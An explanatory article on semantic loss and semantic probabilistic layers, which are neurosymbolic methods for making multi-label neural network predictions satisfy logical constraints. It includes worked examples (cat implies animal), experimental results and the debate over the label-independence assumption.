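# Semantic loss and output layers that guarantee neural predictions satisfy logical constraints

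## Impossible label combinations and the ways to prevent them

Semantic loss and constraint layers are methods for making a neural network's predictions obey logical rules. They belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. Semantic loss dates from 2018, and researchers were still publishing new layers in November 2026. These methods address a problem that arises when a network answers several related questions about the same input, because its answers can contradict one another. For example, a program that tags photographs may label a picture "cat" but not "animal", which must be a mistake whatever the picture shows, since every cat is an animal.

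An impossible combination of labels hardly matters in a photo album, but in other applications a single one ruins the whole answer. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, give the example of a system that recommends combinations of medicines, where including one pair that must never be taken together spoils the recommendation, however good the system is on average. Similarly, a predicted route is unusable if it is missing a stretch of road.

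### How a network arrives at "cat, not animal"

In ordinary classification a network picks one label from a list, but in multi-label classification it can assign any number of labels, so it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) defines a model for this task as a function that gives each label a number between 0 and 1 for each input. The input receives the label when the number exceeds a threshold set by the user, commonly 0.5.

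*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) divides any network that labels images into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers z, and a final layer, which turns z into probabilities for the labels. The simplest final layer is the independent output layer, which Ahmed and colleagues call a "fully independent layer". It handles each label separately. For label i, it computes a weighted sum s = wᵢ · z, using weights that belong to that label alone, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability of a combination of labels is the product of the separate probabilities.

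All the labels draw on the same z, so a network that has trained on enough cats will usually raise "cat" and "animal" together. But nothing in the arithmetic obliges it to. Suppose that for some blurred photograph the layer gives these probabilities:

- cat: 0.6
- dog: 0.3
- animal: 0.45

With a threshold of 0.5, "cat" passes and the other two fail. The output is "cat, not dog, not animal".

### Writing down what is allowed

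Propositional logic deals with facts that are either true or false, and each label can serve as one such fact. "Not", "and" and "or" work much as in ordinary speech, except that "or" always allows both. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as "not A, or B". A constraint is a formula built from labels with these words. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced semantic loss, a combination of labels satisfies the constraint, or is consistent with it, if it makes the formula true.

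The constraint for the photograph, which Ahmed and colleagues also use, is (cat implies animal) and (dog implies animal). It allows five of the eight possible combinations of the three labels. The table also gives the probability that the independent output layer assigns to each combination. For "cat" alone, it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.231.

| Cat | Dog | Animal | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
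| no | no | no | 0.154 | allowed |
| no | no | yes | 0.126 | allowed |
| no | yes | no | 0.066 | forbidden |
| no | yes | yes | 0.054 | allowed |
| yes | no | no | 0.231 | forbidden |
| yes | no | yes | 0.189 | allowed |
| yes | yes | no | 0.099 | forbidden |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.081 | allowed |

"Animal" alone is allowed, since the picture may show a horse, and so is the empty combination. But the most probable row is forbidden, and thresholding at 0.5 always selects the most probable row because it picks the more probable value for each label.

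At a threshold of 0.4, both "cat" and "animal" pass and the output for this photograph is correct, but at any threshold from 0.45 up to just under 0.6 it is wrong. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore distinguish two faults. A logical violation is a forbidden output at the threshold in use. A hierarchy violation is the underlying fault, in which a subclass gets a higher number than the class that contains it. The predictions for this photograph contain a hierarchy violation whatever threshold the user picks. No probability distribution confined to the five allowed rows could produce these three numbers, because every allowed row with a cat also has an animal, so "animal" would have to reach at least 0.6.

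The constraint applies to the final yes-or-no labels, but some neurosymbolic systems allow degrees of truth. In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) illustrate the difference with the formula "happy implies coffee or publication". If happiness has the value 1 and coffee and publication each have 0.5, the formula is fully true in one common fuzzy logic, where "or" adds the two values. But neither 0.5 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the final labels would be "happy, no coffee, no publication", which the formula forbids.

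### How often it happens

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses 22 driving videos in which every box around a road user or traffic light carries some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian" or "turn left". It adds 243 handwritten constraints, typically of the form "not red light, or not green light". The labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which 4,985,868 satisfy the constraints. Six leading models of the time broke at least one constraint in more than 90% of their predictions. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that this share is at least 89% whatever score threshold is used to attach a label. If the threshold is low enough, the model attaches every label, including red and green together, and if it is high enough, the model attaches none, which breaks the rule that each box must contain some agent.

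Newer models also give contradictory labels. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked models that answer questions about images to place each picture at every level of a biological taxonomy, using one four-choice question per level. A model might recognise an anemone fish but fail to classify it as a vertebrate. On plants, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the right species for 62.95% of pictures but got every level right for only 35.53%. So for about 27% of pictures, it chose the right species but at least one wrong higher group, which is an impossible combination.

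A more recent case involves judge models, which are language models that decide whether a conversation breaks a given rule. A conversation that breaks one rule in a set also breaks the set, an implication of the same form as "cat implies animal". In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 scenarios. They asked about the whole set in one call and about each rule in a separate call. The verdicts contradicted each other in roughly 10 to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80% of those with 57. The contradictions nearly disappeared when a judge had to give all its verdicts in a single response. This fits the diagnosis for the independent output layer, that answers produced separately need not agree.

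### Three ways to keep score

Some wrong answers are also impossible. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) distinguishes incorrect predictions, which disagree with what is true, from inconsistent ones, which break a known rule. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026) give the example of a family tree in which Alice's husband is Emmanuel, but one model answers Christopher and another answers Daniel. An accuracy score treats the two answers alike, even though Daniel is Alice's brother and so cannot be her husband.

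Three measures recur in the experiments on constraints:

- **Exact match** is the share of test cases in which every label is right.
- **Hamming score** is the share of individual labels that are right, whether or not the combination is allowed.
- **Consistency rate** is the share of test cases in which the output satisfies the constraint, right or wrong.

Suppose the blurred photograph does show a cat, so that the correct output is "cat, animal". Four possible outputs then score as follows.

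| Output | Exact match | Hamming score | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | no | 2/3 | no |
| dog, animal | no | 1/3 | yes |
| no labels | no | 1/3 | yes |
| cat, animal | yes | 3/3 | yes |

The forbidden output has a better Hamming score than two allowed ones. However, if every correct answer in the test set satisfies the constraint, the exact match rate cannot exceed the consistency rate, because every exact match is also consistent. Labelling mistakes can break this condition. Giunchiglia and colleagues had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the camera vehicle and away from it at once, because some human labels violated it by mistake.

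On real tasks, the measures can differ widely. Xu and colleagues trained a plain network to mark the edges of the shortest path across a small grid. It got 85.91% of the edges right, but only 6.99% of its outputs were valid paths and 5.62% were the correct path. (Xu and colleagues call exact match "coherent" accuracy and the Hamming score "incoherent" accuracy, while Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz use "coherent" to mean consistent.) The measures can also move in opposite directions. When Ahmed and colleagues added a constraint layer to a network that finds routes on maps from the game Warcraft, exact match rose from 55.0% to 78.2% and consistency from 56.9% to 100%, but the Hamming score fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. This can happen because a valid route that differs from the correct one can get many squares wrong, while a broken copy of the correct route may get only one wrong.

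Higher accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Delplanque and colleagues compared two systems that fill in missing family relations. The system that ranked the right answers higher, scoring 0.912 versus 0.874 on a standard ranking measure, averaged 426 violations per strict rule, while the other averaged 62.5.

### Three places to act

An engineer who wants fewer impossible outputs can intervene during training, in the last layer, or after the network has finished.

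Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Semantic loss is a term added to this number that grows as the network puts more probability on forbidden combinations, so training steers the network away from them. The term is not used after training, and nothing then checks the network's outputs. Semantic loss is therefore a soft constraint method, which encourages consistency but does not guarantee it for any single prediction. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) accordingly classes it as a soft signal.

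Another option is to replace the independent output layer with a constraint layer, whose outputs always satisfy the constraints. The network trains with this layer in place, so its weights adapt to it. Ahmed and colleagues take this approach, as do Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz.

Repair changes a forbidden answer into an allowed one without modifying the trained network. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that this suits a company with a black-box model it does not want to modify. Repair can guarantee consistency as well as an output layer can, but the network learns nothing from the constraint. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), who work with numerical constraints, warn in *CAffNet* that corrections added after training may give worse answers than a network trained with the correction in place.

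The same computation is a layer if the network is trained with it in place, and a repair if it is applied only after training. The methods can also be combined, and in the driving experiments the best model used both an extra loss term and a corrected output.

### What counts as a hard guarantee

Konathala and colleagues call a model compliant if the output given by its highest scores satisfies the constraints for every input, including blurred photographs, random noise and pictures altered to fool the network. A hard guarantee is a proof that a model is compliant whatever the network's weights. Such a proof can be short. If the final step can return only the five allowed rows of the table, nothing earlier in the network can cause a forbidden output.

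Ahmed and colleagues set the stricter requirement that every forbidden combination have probability zero. The difference matters when a system draws its output at random according to the probabilities. If "animal" is raised from 0.45 to 0.7 in the example, thresholding gives the permissible "cat, animal". But the independent output layer still gives "cat" alone a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126, so about one random draw in eight would return that forbidden combination.

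A perfect consistency rate on a test set is much weaker evidence than a guarantee built into the output layer. If a network breaks no constraint on 10,000 test images, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.03%, by the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). For a service that handles a million images a day, that is up to 300 daily violations. The bound also assumes the new images resemble the test images.

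Formal verification covers inputs that nobody has tested. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes the main variant, in which a program translates the trained network and the property in question into one large logical formula, then searches for an input that breaks the property. The property is proved if no such input exists; otherwise, the search can produce a counterexample that refutes it. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so retraining the network requires a new proof. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz add that verification scales poorly to large networks. A constraint layer avoids this difficulty because its proof doesn't require analysing the network underneath.

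It can do so only because the constraint mentions nothing but labels. Xie and colleagues consider the requirement that a self-driving car brake when a stop sign comes into view. Writing that as a formula over the camera's pixels would require describing every possible stop sign, at every angle and in every position. The constraint "cat implies animal" needs no description of cats. But because it covers only labels, a program that attached no labels to any picture would also satisfy it.

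## Semantic loss: a training penalty equal to the surprise of satisfying the constraint

For the blurred photograph of a cat, the independent output layer gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "animal" 0.45. Drawing the three labels independently with these probabilities would produce one of the five allowed combinations 60.4% of the time, since 0.154 + 0.126 + 0.054 + 0.189 + 0.081 = 0.604. This total is the constraint's weighted model count. In logic, a "model" of a formula is a combination that makes it true, and each model's weight here is its probability.

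Semantic loss, as Xu and colleagues define it, is the negative logarithm of the weighted model count. For a constraint α and a list of label probabilities p:

L(α, p) = −log Σ P(x), with the sum running over every combination x that satisfies α

P(x), the probability of one row of the table, is the product of pᵢ for each label x contains and 1 − pᵢ for each label it lacks. For the photograph, the loss is −ln 0.604, or about 0.504. The loss would be zero if all the probability lay on allowed combinations, and it grows without limit as their total probability approaches zero. In information theory, the negative logarithm of an event's probability is its "surprise", so semantic loss is the surprise of finding that randomly drawn labels satisfy the constraint.

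During training, this number joins the ordinary loss, which compares the network's output with the correct labels:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × semantic loss

The engineer chooses the weight w. Semantic loss does not use correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled photographs. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) therefore describes such penalties as well suited to semi-supervised learning, where only part of the training data has labels.

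Training adjusts each probability to reduce the loss. For the photograph, the slope of the semantic loss is about −1.19 for "animal", +0.64 for "cat" and +0.36 for "dog", so training raises "animal" and lowers "cat" and "dog". Both changes make a contradiction less likely, but lowering "cat" is wrong if the photograph shows a cat. Removing both "cat" and "dog" would satisfy the constraint just as well as adding "animal", so the network has to learn which to do from labelled examples, through the ordinary loss.

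### Where the formula comes from

Many other penalties would also fall as violations become rarer. Xu and colleagues justify theirs by listing properties that a penalty should have, which they call axioms, and proving that only one function has them all. Four of these axioms are:

- Monotonicity: a stricter constraint never has a lower loss. If the constraint also ruled out "cat" and "dog" together, the allowed probability would fall from 0.604 to 0.523 and the loss would rise from 0.504 to 0.648.
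- Identity: if the network gives every label a probability of 0 or 1, and the constraint requires exactly those labels, the loss is zero.
- Label-literal correspondence: if the constraint is a single label, such as "animal", the loss is proportional to −log p. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a labelled example.
- Differentiability: the loss changes smoothly with each probability, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, can reduce it.

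The uniqueness theorem also needs some less obvious axioms. One, additive independence, requires the loss for two constraints together to be the sum of their separate losses if they have no labels in common. Another, exponential additivity, applies to two formulas that cannot both be true. It requires that, for some positive constant K, the value of K^(−L) for their disjunction be the sum of its values for each formula, where L is the loss.

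These are enough to derive the definition. A complete combination such as "cat, not dog, animal" is three single-label constraints joined by "and", so its loss is the sum of three cross-entropies, and K^(−L) is the product of three probabilities. Any constraint is equivalent to its allowed combinations joined by "or". No two of these combinations can occur together, so their probabilities add, and the sum is the weighted model count. The loss is therefore fixed except for a constant multiplier, which the weight w absorbs.

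Label independence is an axiom in this argument. The theorem therefore identifies the right penalty for a network that treats its labels as independent, but does not justify building the network that way.

### One rule written two ways

The constraint on the photograph, (cat implies animal) and (dog implies animal), can also be written as "animal, or neither cat nor dog", which allows the same five combinations. The semantic loss is 0.504 either way. This follows from monotonicity, because each formula implies the other, so neither can have a lower loss.

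Fuzzy-logic penalties, the older alternative, lack this property. They treat each probability as a degree of truth and replace the logical words with arithmetic. In the version that Xu and colleagues tried, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a or b" becomes a + b but never more than 1, and "a and b" becomes a + b − 1 but never less than 0. Another common version multiplies the values for "and" and uses a + b − ab for "or". For the photograph, the results are:

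| Formula | Fuzzy, with sums | Fuzzy, with products | Weighted model count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not cat, or animal) and (not dog, or animal) | 0.85 | 0.559 | 0.604 |
| animal, or (not cat and not dog) | 0.55 | 0.604 | 0.604 |

If the penalty is one minus the formula's truth value, the version with sums gives a penalty of 0.15 for the first formula and 0.45 for the second. An engineer who rewrote the first formula as the second just to tidy it up would triple the penalty.

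*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) explains that the version with products treats two rules as independent when it multiplies their scores. This is correct only if the rules share no labels, and here both mention "animal". The error can be arbitrarily large, although the paper adds that such penalties often work well in training.

The experimental case against fuzzy penalties is weaker than the logical one. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule that exactly one label is true. One had the constant value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave the network anything to learn from, and Xu and colleagues reported no results for them. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later compared semantic loss with a fuzzy penalty that uses products, on two collections of text in which a network had to identify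 entities and the relations between them. Trained on ten labelled examples per relation, the network got 22.23% of cases in the first collection fully right with semantic loss and 19.22% with the fuzzy penalty. In the second collection, the fuzzy penalty was slightly ahead at two of the seven training-set sizes.

### Computing the loss with a circuit

Adding up rows is feasible for three labels, but each extra label doubles the number of rows. A 4×4 grid has 24 edges, so a table with one label per edge has nearly 17 million rows.

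A shortcut that needs no table is to split on one label at a time, as *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does. If "animal" is true, the constraint holds whatever the other labels are. If "animal" is false, the constraint holds only if "cat" and "dog" are both false, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The weighted model count is therefore 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.28 = 0.604.

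A circuit stores such a calculation so the computer can reuse it for every training example. Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with the rule that exactly one of three labels is true. Suppose the labels are "cat", "dog" and "horse", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

1. Compile. A program turns the rule into a network of "and" and "or" gates. One possible result is: (cat and not dog and not horse) or (not cat and ((dog and not horse) or (not dog and horse))).
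2. Replace. Each "and" becomes a product and each "or" becomes a sum. The input "cat" becomes 0.6 and "not cat" becomes 0.4, and so on for the other labels.
3. Evaluate upward. The first branch gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. In the second, the inner "or" gives 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.152. The total is 0.488, so the loss is −ln 0.488, or about 0.717.
4. Differentiate downward. A second pass, from the top of the circuit to its inputs, finds how much the total would change with each probability. For "cat", the slope is 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18, because 0.56 multiplies "cat" and 0.38 multiplies "not cat". For "dog" it is −0.24 and for "horse" −0.26.

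Training therefore raises the probability of "cat" and lowers the other two. The network becomes more confident in its existing top prediction, even though the picture is unlabelled.

The replacement in step 2 is valid only for circuits that are deterministic and decomposable. In a deterministic circuit, the branches of an "or" can never be true together. The formula "animal, or (not cat and not dog)" is not deterministic. Adding the probabilities of its branches gives 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73, which is too high because the case where only "animal" is true (probability 0.126) is counted twice. In a decomposable circuit, the parts of an "and" share no labels. The original constraint is not decomposable, so multiplying the probabilities of its two rules gives the incorrect 0.559 in the table above. Compilation finds an equivalent formula that has both properties.

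Once the circuit exists, each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For the exactly-one rule with n labels, this cuts the work from around n² steps to around n. But for some constraints the circuit is unmanageably large. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports, for example, that no exact compiler can yet handle the rules of an ordinary 9×9 Sudoku.

### The experiments of 2018

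Xu and colleagues first tested semantic loss on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The constraint was that exactly one of the ten digit labels is true. They kept the correct labels of 100 training images, hid the rest, and trained the same network with and without semantic loss, ten times each. Average accuracy on 10,000 test images rose from 78.46% to 98.38%.

This gain came from the effect in step 4, which pushed the network to make confident predictions on the unlabelled images. Ruling out impossible outputs had little to do with it, because a digit classifier always answers with exactly one digit, the highest-scoring one. An ordinary entropy penalty, which rewards confidence without using any constraint, reached 96.27%, so most of the gain did not require logic. Xu and colleagues also set aside 10,000 training images to tune the weight w, so the experiment used more than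 100 labels in all.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy with 100 labels rose from 69.45% to 86.74%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy with 4,000 labels rose from 77.13% to 81.79% in a single run.

With all the labels available, the gains disappeared. Adding semantic loss changed accuracy from 99.34% to 99.36% on MNIST, from 89.87% to 89.81% on Fashion-MNIST and from 90.96% to 90.92% on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues explain that the network could fit the labelled training data almost perfectly, and because those labels always satisfy the constraint, the semantic loss was already nearly zero.

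They then turned to constraints that a network learns less easily from the labels. One task was the shortest-path problem described earlier, on a 4×4 grid with a third of its edges missing. In the other, the network saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four more. The predicted ranking used 16 yes-or-no labels, one for each kind of sushi in each position, so only 24 of 65,536 combinations were valid. Both tasks had full supervision.

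| Task | Semantic loss | Exact match | Hamming score | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | no | 5.62% | 85.91% | 6.99% |
| Grid paths | yes | 28.51% | 83.14% | 69.89% |
| Sushi rankings | no | 1.01% | 75.78% | 2.72% |
| Sushi rankings | yes | 13.59% | 72.43% | 55.28% |

With semantic loss, the network became about ten times as likely to produce a valid path and five times as likely to produce the right one. The share of valid paths that were correct fell from 80% to 41%, so most of the additional valid paths were wrong. The networks were deliberately simple because the aim was to show the effect of the loss rather than to set records.

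More recent results show a similar pattern. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which has language models write the constraints, found that semantic loss barely changed average F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false labels. The change was at most 0.02 when the generated formulas matched the intended ones. Gains were largest in the most tightly constrained tasks, reaching 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku.

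### Why a low loss is not a guarantee

After training with semantic loss, 30% of the grid outputs were still not valid paths. A longer training run or a larger weight might reduce this share, but neither could guarantee that it is zero. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that, with any penalty, training can trade some violations for a better fit to the labels.

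In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5, the output can be forbidden only if "animal" is no higher than 0.5 and either "cat" or "dog" is at least 0.5. The allowed probability is then at most 0.75 and the loss is at least 0.288, so a loss below 0.288 on a photograph guarantees that its output is allowed. But if the loss averages 0.01 over a set of photographs, up to 3.5% of them could still have a loss of 0.288 and a forbidden output. The average guarantees nothing about photographs outside the set.

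An engineer could compute the loss for each new photograph and reject the output when the loss is too high. This check would provide the guarantee regardless of how the network was trained.

### Adding confidence in valid answers

Semantic loss is zero whenever a distribution puts all its probability on allowed combinations, even if it spreads that probability evenly over all of them. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues therefore add a second penalty based on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when a single combination has all the probability.

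An ordinary entropy penalty could make the network more confident in a forbidden output, because the most probable combination for the blurred photograph is "cat" alone, at 0.231. Neuro-symbolic entropy regularisation first removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the others to add up to 1. "Cat, animal" then leads with 0.189/0.604 = 0.313. The entropy of the five rescaled probabilities is about 1.52, close to the maximum of 1.61, so the network can still become much more confident. The aim, as described in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024), is for the network to "only grow confident in valid predictions". The circuit can also compute this entropy if all branches of each "or" mention the same labels, a property called smoothness.

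Combining the two penalties raised consistency from 69.9% to 91.6% on the grid and from 69.8% to 96.0% on the sushi rankings. Exact match rose much less, from 28.5% to 30.1% on the grid and from 15.0% to 18.2% on the rankings. On the Warcraft maps, consistency rose only from 67.4% to 69.8%, while exact match rose from 50.9% to 55.0%. These results can depend a lot on the details of training, since semantic loss alone had reached only 55.28% consistency on the same sushi data in 2018.

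### The dispute over independence

More confidence is desirable only if it is justified. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that semantic loss already makes networks overconfident when the labels are independent.

Suppose the photograph is so blurred that it is equally likely to show a cat or an empty cushion. The right answer is a probability of 0.5 for "cat, animal" and 0.5 for no labels at all. The constraint allows both combinations. But an independent output layer can only give "cat" and "animal" a probability of 0.5 each, and the product rule then gives "cat" without "animal" a probability of 0.25. The semantic loss is 0.288, although each separate probability is exactly right. The network can remove this penalty only by becoming certain that there is no cat or certain that there is an animal, and the picture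 supports neither.

van Krieken and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their proof uses implicants, which are partial lists of labels that settle the constraint whatever the remaining labels turn out to be. For the photograph, "animal" is an implicant, and so is "not cat, not dog". An independent layer has zero semantic loss if and only if the labels to which it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 form an implicant. So it must be certain that there is an animal, or certain that there is neither a cat nor a dog.

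The same analysis shows that the minima, where the loss is zero, are often disconnected. With the exactly-one rule for three labels, there are three minima, one for each label, and every path between them passes through higher loss. A network that has settled on the wrong label may therefore get stuck. This problem is less serious than the overconfidence. It is less clear how much it matters in practice, because the proof is about the probabilities, not the network's weights, and the loss of a deep network is uneven anyway.

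Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias comes from leaving out negative examples, inputs that break the rule. They tested this with pairs of handwritten digits that stood for a red and a green light, where 1 meant on and 0 meant off. The rule was that the lights could not both be on, and each training pair was labelled only by whether it obeyed the rule. An independent network trained with negative examples learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly, while one trained without them predicted that both lights were off in every picture.

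This defence does not carry over to a rule like "cat implies animal", because no photograph shows a cat that is not an animal, so there are no negative examples to include. Faronius and Dos Martires attribute the missing term to the original semantic loss, but the definition by Xu and colleagues does not include it. Faronius and Dos Martires also point out that semantic loss normally accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled data, which can counteract the bias even for such a rule.

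In a rejoinder, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on pairs of 0s and 1s, labelled only as same or different. The data include both kinds of pair, but they cannot show which digit is which. In all 20 training runs, an independent network learned to tell whether the digits differed, but in 11 of them it confidently read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. For a differing pair, the network should assign 50% to "0, 1" and 50% to "1, 0", which an independent layer cannot express.

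The two sets of experiments are compatible. In the traffic-light task, a pair that breaks the rule must be two 1s, so the data identify the digits and leave no uncertainty to represent. Independence does harm when several allowed answers fit the data. A more flexible layer is not always better, either. On the traffic lights, a layer with a separate output for each of the four combinations recognised 69.32% of the digits, while the independent layer recognised 99.87%. A network that predicted the second digit using its own prediction for the first reached 99.91%.

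### Letting the labels depend on one another

One remedy is to average several independent predictors. In the cat-or-cushion example, one predictor can be certain of "cat, animal" and another of no labels. Each satisfies the constraint, so the mixture has zero semantic loss while keeping the 50% uncertainty. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) trains such a mixture with a version of semantic loss and a term that discourages the predictors from all giving the same answer. Semantic probabilistic layers can also use mixtures. The 2024 paper on independence proves that two predictors are enough to connect the minima, but the number needed to represent every possible uncertainty can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

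Another remedy is to predict the labels in stages. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes models that start with every label hidden and reveal a few at a time. Labels are independent within each step, which keeps the calculation manageable, but each step depends on the labels already revealed. For example, "cat" can become more likely once "animal" has been revealed.

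They compared this diffusion model with semantic loss on an addition task in which the sums do not determine the digits. Both methods got more than 99% of the sums right. Semantic loss identified 42.88% of the digits correctly, with an average gap of 70.61 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. One version of the diffusion model identified 71.16% correctly, with a gap of 4.62 points. On combinations of digits unlike those in training, semantic loss got 0.48% of the sums right and the diffusion model got 28.31%.

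## A layer that gives forbidden combinations zero probability

Semantic loss discourages forbidden combinations during training, but an independent output layer can still produce them afterwards. The semantic probabilistic layer, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces that output layer with one that gives every forbidden combination a probability of exactly zero:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

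Here y is a combination of labels for the input x, and the network controls q, a probability distribution over combinations. The factor c is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

If q comes from an independent output layer, Z is the weighted model count, which is 0.604 for the blurred photograph. The layer deletes the three forbidden rows and divides the probabilities in the other five by 0.604.

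| Labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.231 | 0 |
| cat, animal | 0.189 | 0.313 |
| none | 0.154 | 0.255 |
| animal | 0.126 | 0.209 |
| cat, dog | 0.099 | 0 |
| cat, dog, animal | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| dog | 0.066 | 0 |
| dog, animal | 0.054 | 0.089 |

With "cat" alone gone, "cat, animal" leads, and this is what the layer outputs.

The layer has to choose a whole combination rather than threshold each label. After the division, "cat" has a total probability of 0.447 and "animal" has 0.745, so thresholding at 0.5 would return only "animal", which is allowed. But if exactly one of three labels must be true and all three are equally likely, each has a probability of one third, and thresholding would return no labels, which the rule forbids.

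### Training through the division

The network trains with the layer in place. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the layer gives to the correct combination, which can also be written as:

loss = −log q(correct combination) + log Z

If the photograph shows a cat, this is 1.666 − 0.504 = 1.162. The 0.504 is the semantic loss, which is subtracted here instead of added. The new layer's loss depends only on the probability q gives the correct combination relative to the other allowed ones, so the total probability q gives to forbidden combinations doesn't affect it.

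This freedom helps with the photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or an empty cushion, where semantic loss pushes an independent output layer into false certainty. With this layer, q can give "cat" 0.99, "dog" 0 and "animal" 0.01. The layer then removes "cat" without "animal", which has 98% of the probability. This leaves 0.0099 for "cat, animal", 0.0099 for no labels and 0.0001 for "animal" alone. Dividing by their sum, 0.0199, gives the first two 49.7% each, very close to the correct 50%.

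The label probabilities that produce this good answer make no sense on their own. Removing the layer after training could therefore leave a network that violates the constraint more than one trained without the constraint.

The training labels must also satisfy the constraint. An example whose label breaks it gets zero probability, so its loss is infinite. Human annotators sometimes make such mistakes, as they did in the driving videos. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a wrong constraint, such as one written by a non-expert, can lead to mistakes or bias in the predictions.

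### Six requirements

Ahmed and colleagues designed the layer to meet six requirements:

- Probabilistic: the outputs are proper probabilities that add up to 1.
- Expressive: the layer can represent correlations between labels.
- Consistent: every forbidden combination has a probability of zero.
- General: the layer accepts a rich language of constraints, such as propositional logic.
- Modular: the layer fits on top of any network and can train together with it.
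- Efficient: the time for a prediction grows in proportion to the size of the predictor and of the constraint's representation.

They rated existing methods against this list. Two of these also guarantee consistency. The max-based layer of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz raises the score of a class to at least that of its subclasses. The layer that Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues proposed in *MultiplexNet* (2021) has a separate branch for each way of satisfying the constraint.

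| Requirement | Independent output layer | Semantic loss | Max-based layer | MultiplexNet | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Expressive | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Consistent | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| General | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Modular | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficient | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

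The new layer meets all the criteria, but this is less surprising given that its inventors chose them. The efficiency requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because it takes the size of the constraint's representation as given, and that size can grow exponentially with the size of the constraint.

### Two circuits that divide the labels alike

To compute Z without listing every allowed combination, Ahmed and colleagues represent both q and c as circuits.

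Compiling the constraint produces the circuit for c, as for semantic loss. The adjustable numbers in the circuit for q are the label probabilities at its inputs and the weights on the branches of its sums. A small extra network, called the gating function, computes these numbers from the list z that the feature extractor produces.

To find Z, the computer multiplies the two circuits and sums the result. This is fast if the circuits are compatible, which means that their products divide the labels into the same groups. For the photograph, the constraint circuit has two branches:

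- "animal" is true, and "cat" and "dog" can be anything
- "animal" is false, and so are "cat" and "dog"

Both branches separate "animal" from the pair "cat" and "dog". Suppose q does the same, so that one of its branches has the form A × B, where A depends only on "animal" and B only on the other two labels. Multiplying it by a branch C × D of the constraint circuit gives (A × C) × (B × D). The two brackets share no labels, so the computer can sum each one separately and multiply the totals. If q had grouped "cat" with "animal" instead, "cat" would appear in both brackets, and the computer could not sum them separately.

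Multiplying the circuits can mean pairing every part of one with every part of the other. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, for compatible, smooth and decomposable circuits, computing Z takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. With 1,000 parts in one circuit and 10,000 in the other, that is about ten million steps. In practice, the multiplied circuit is usually smaller than this bound.

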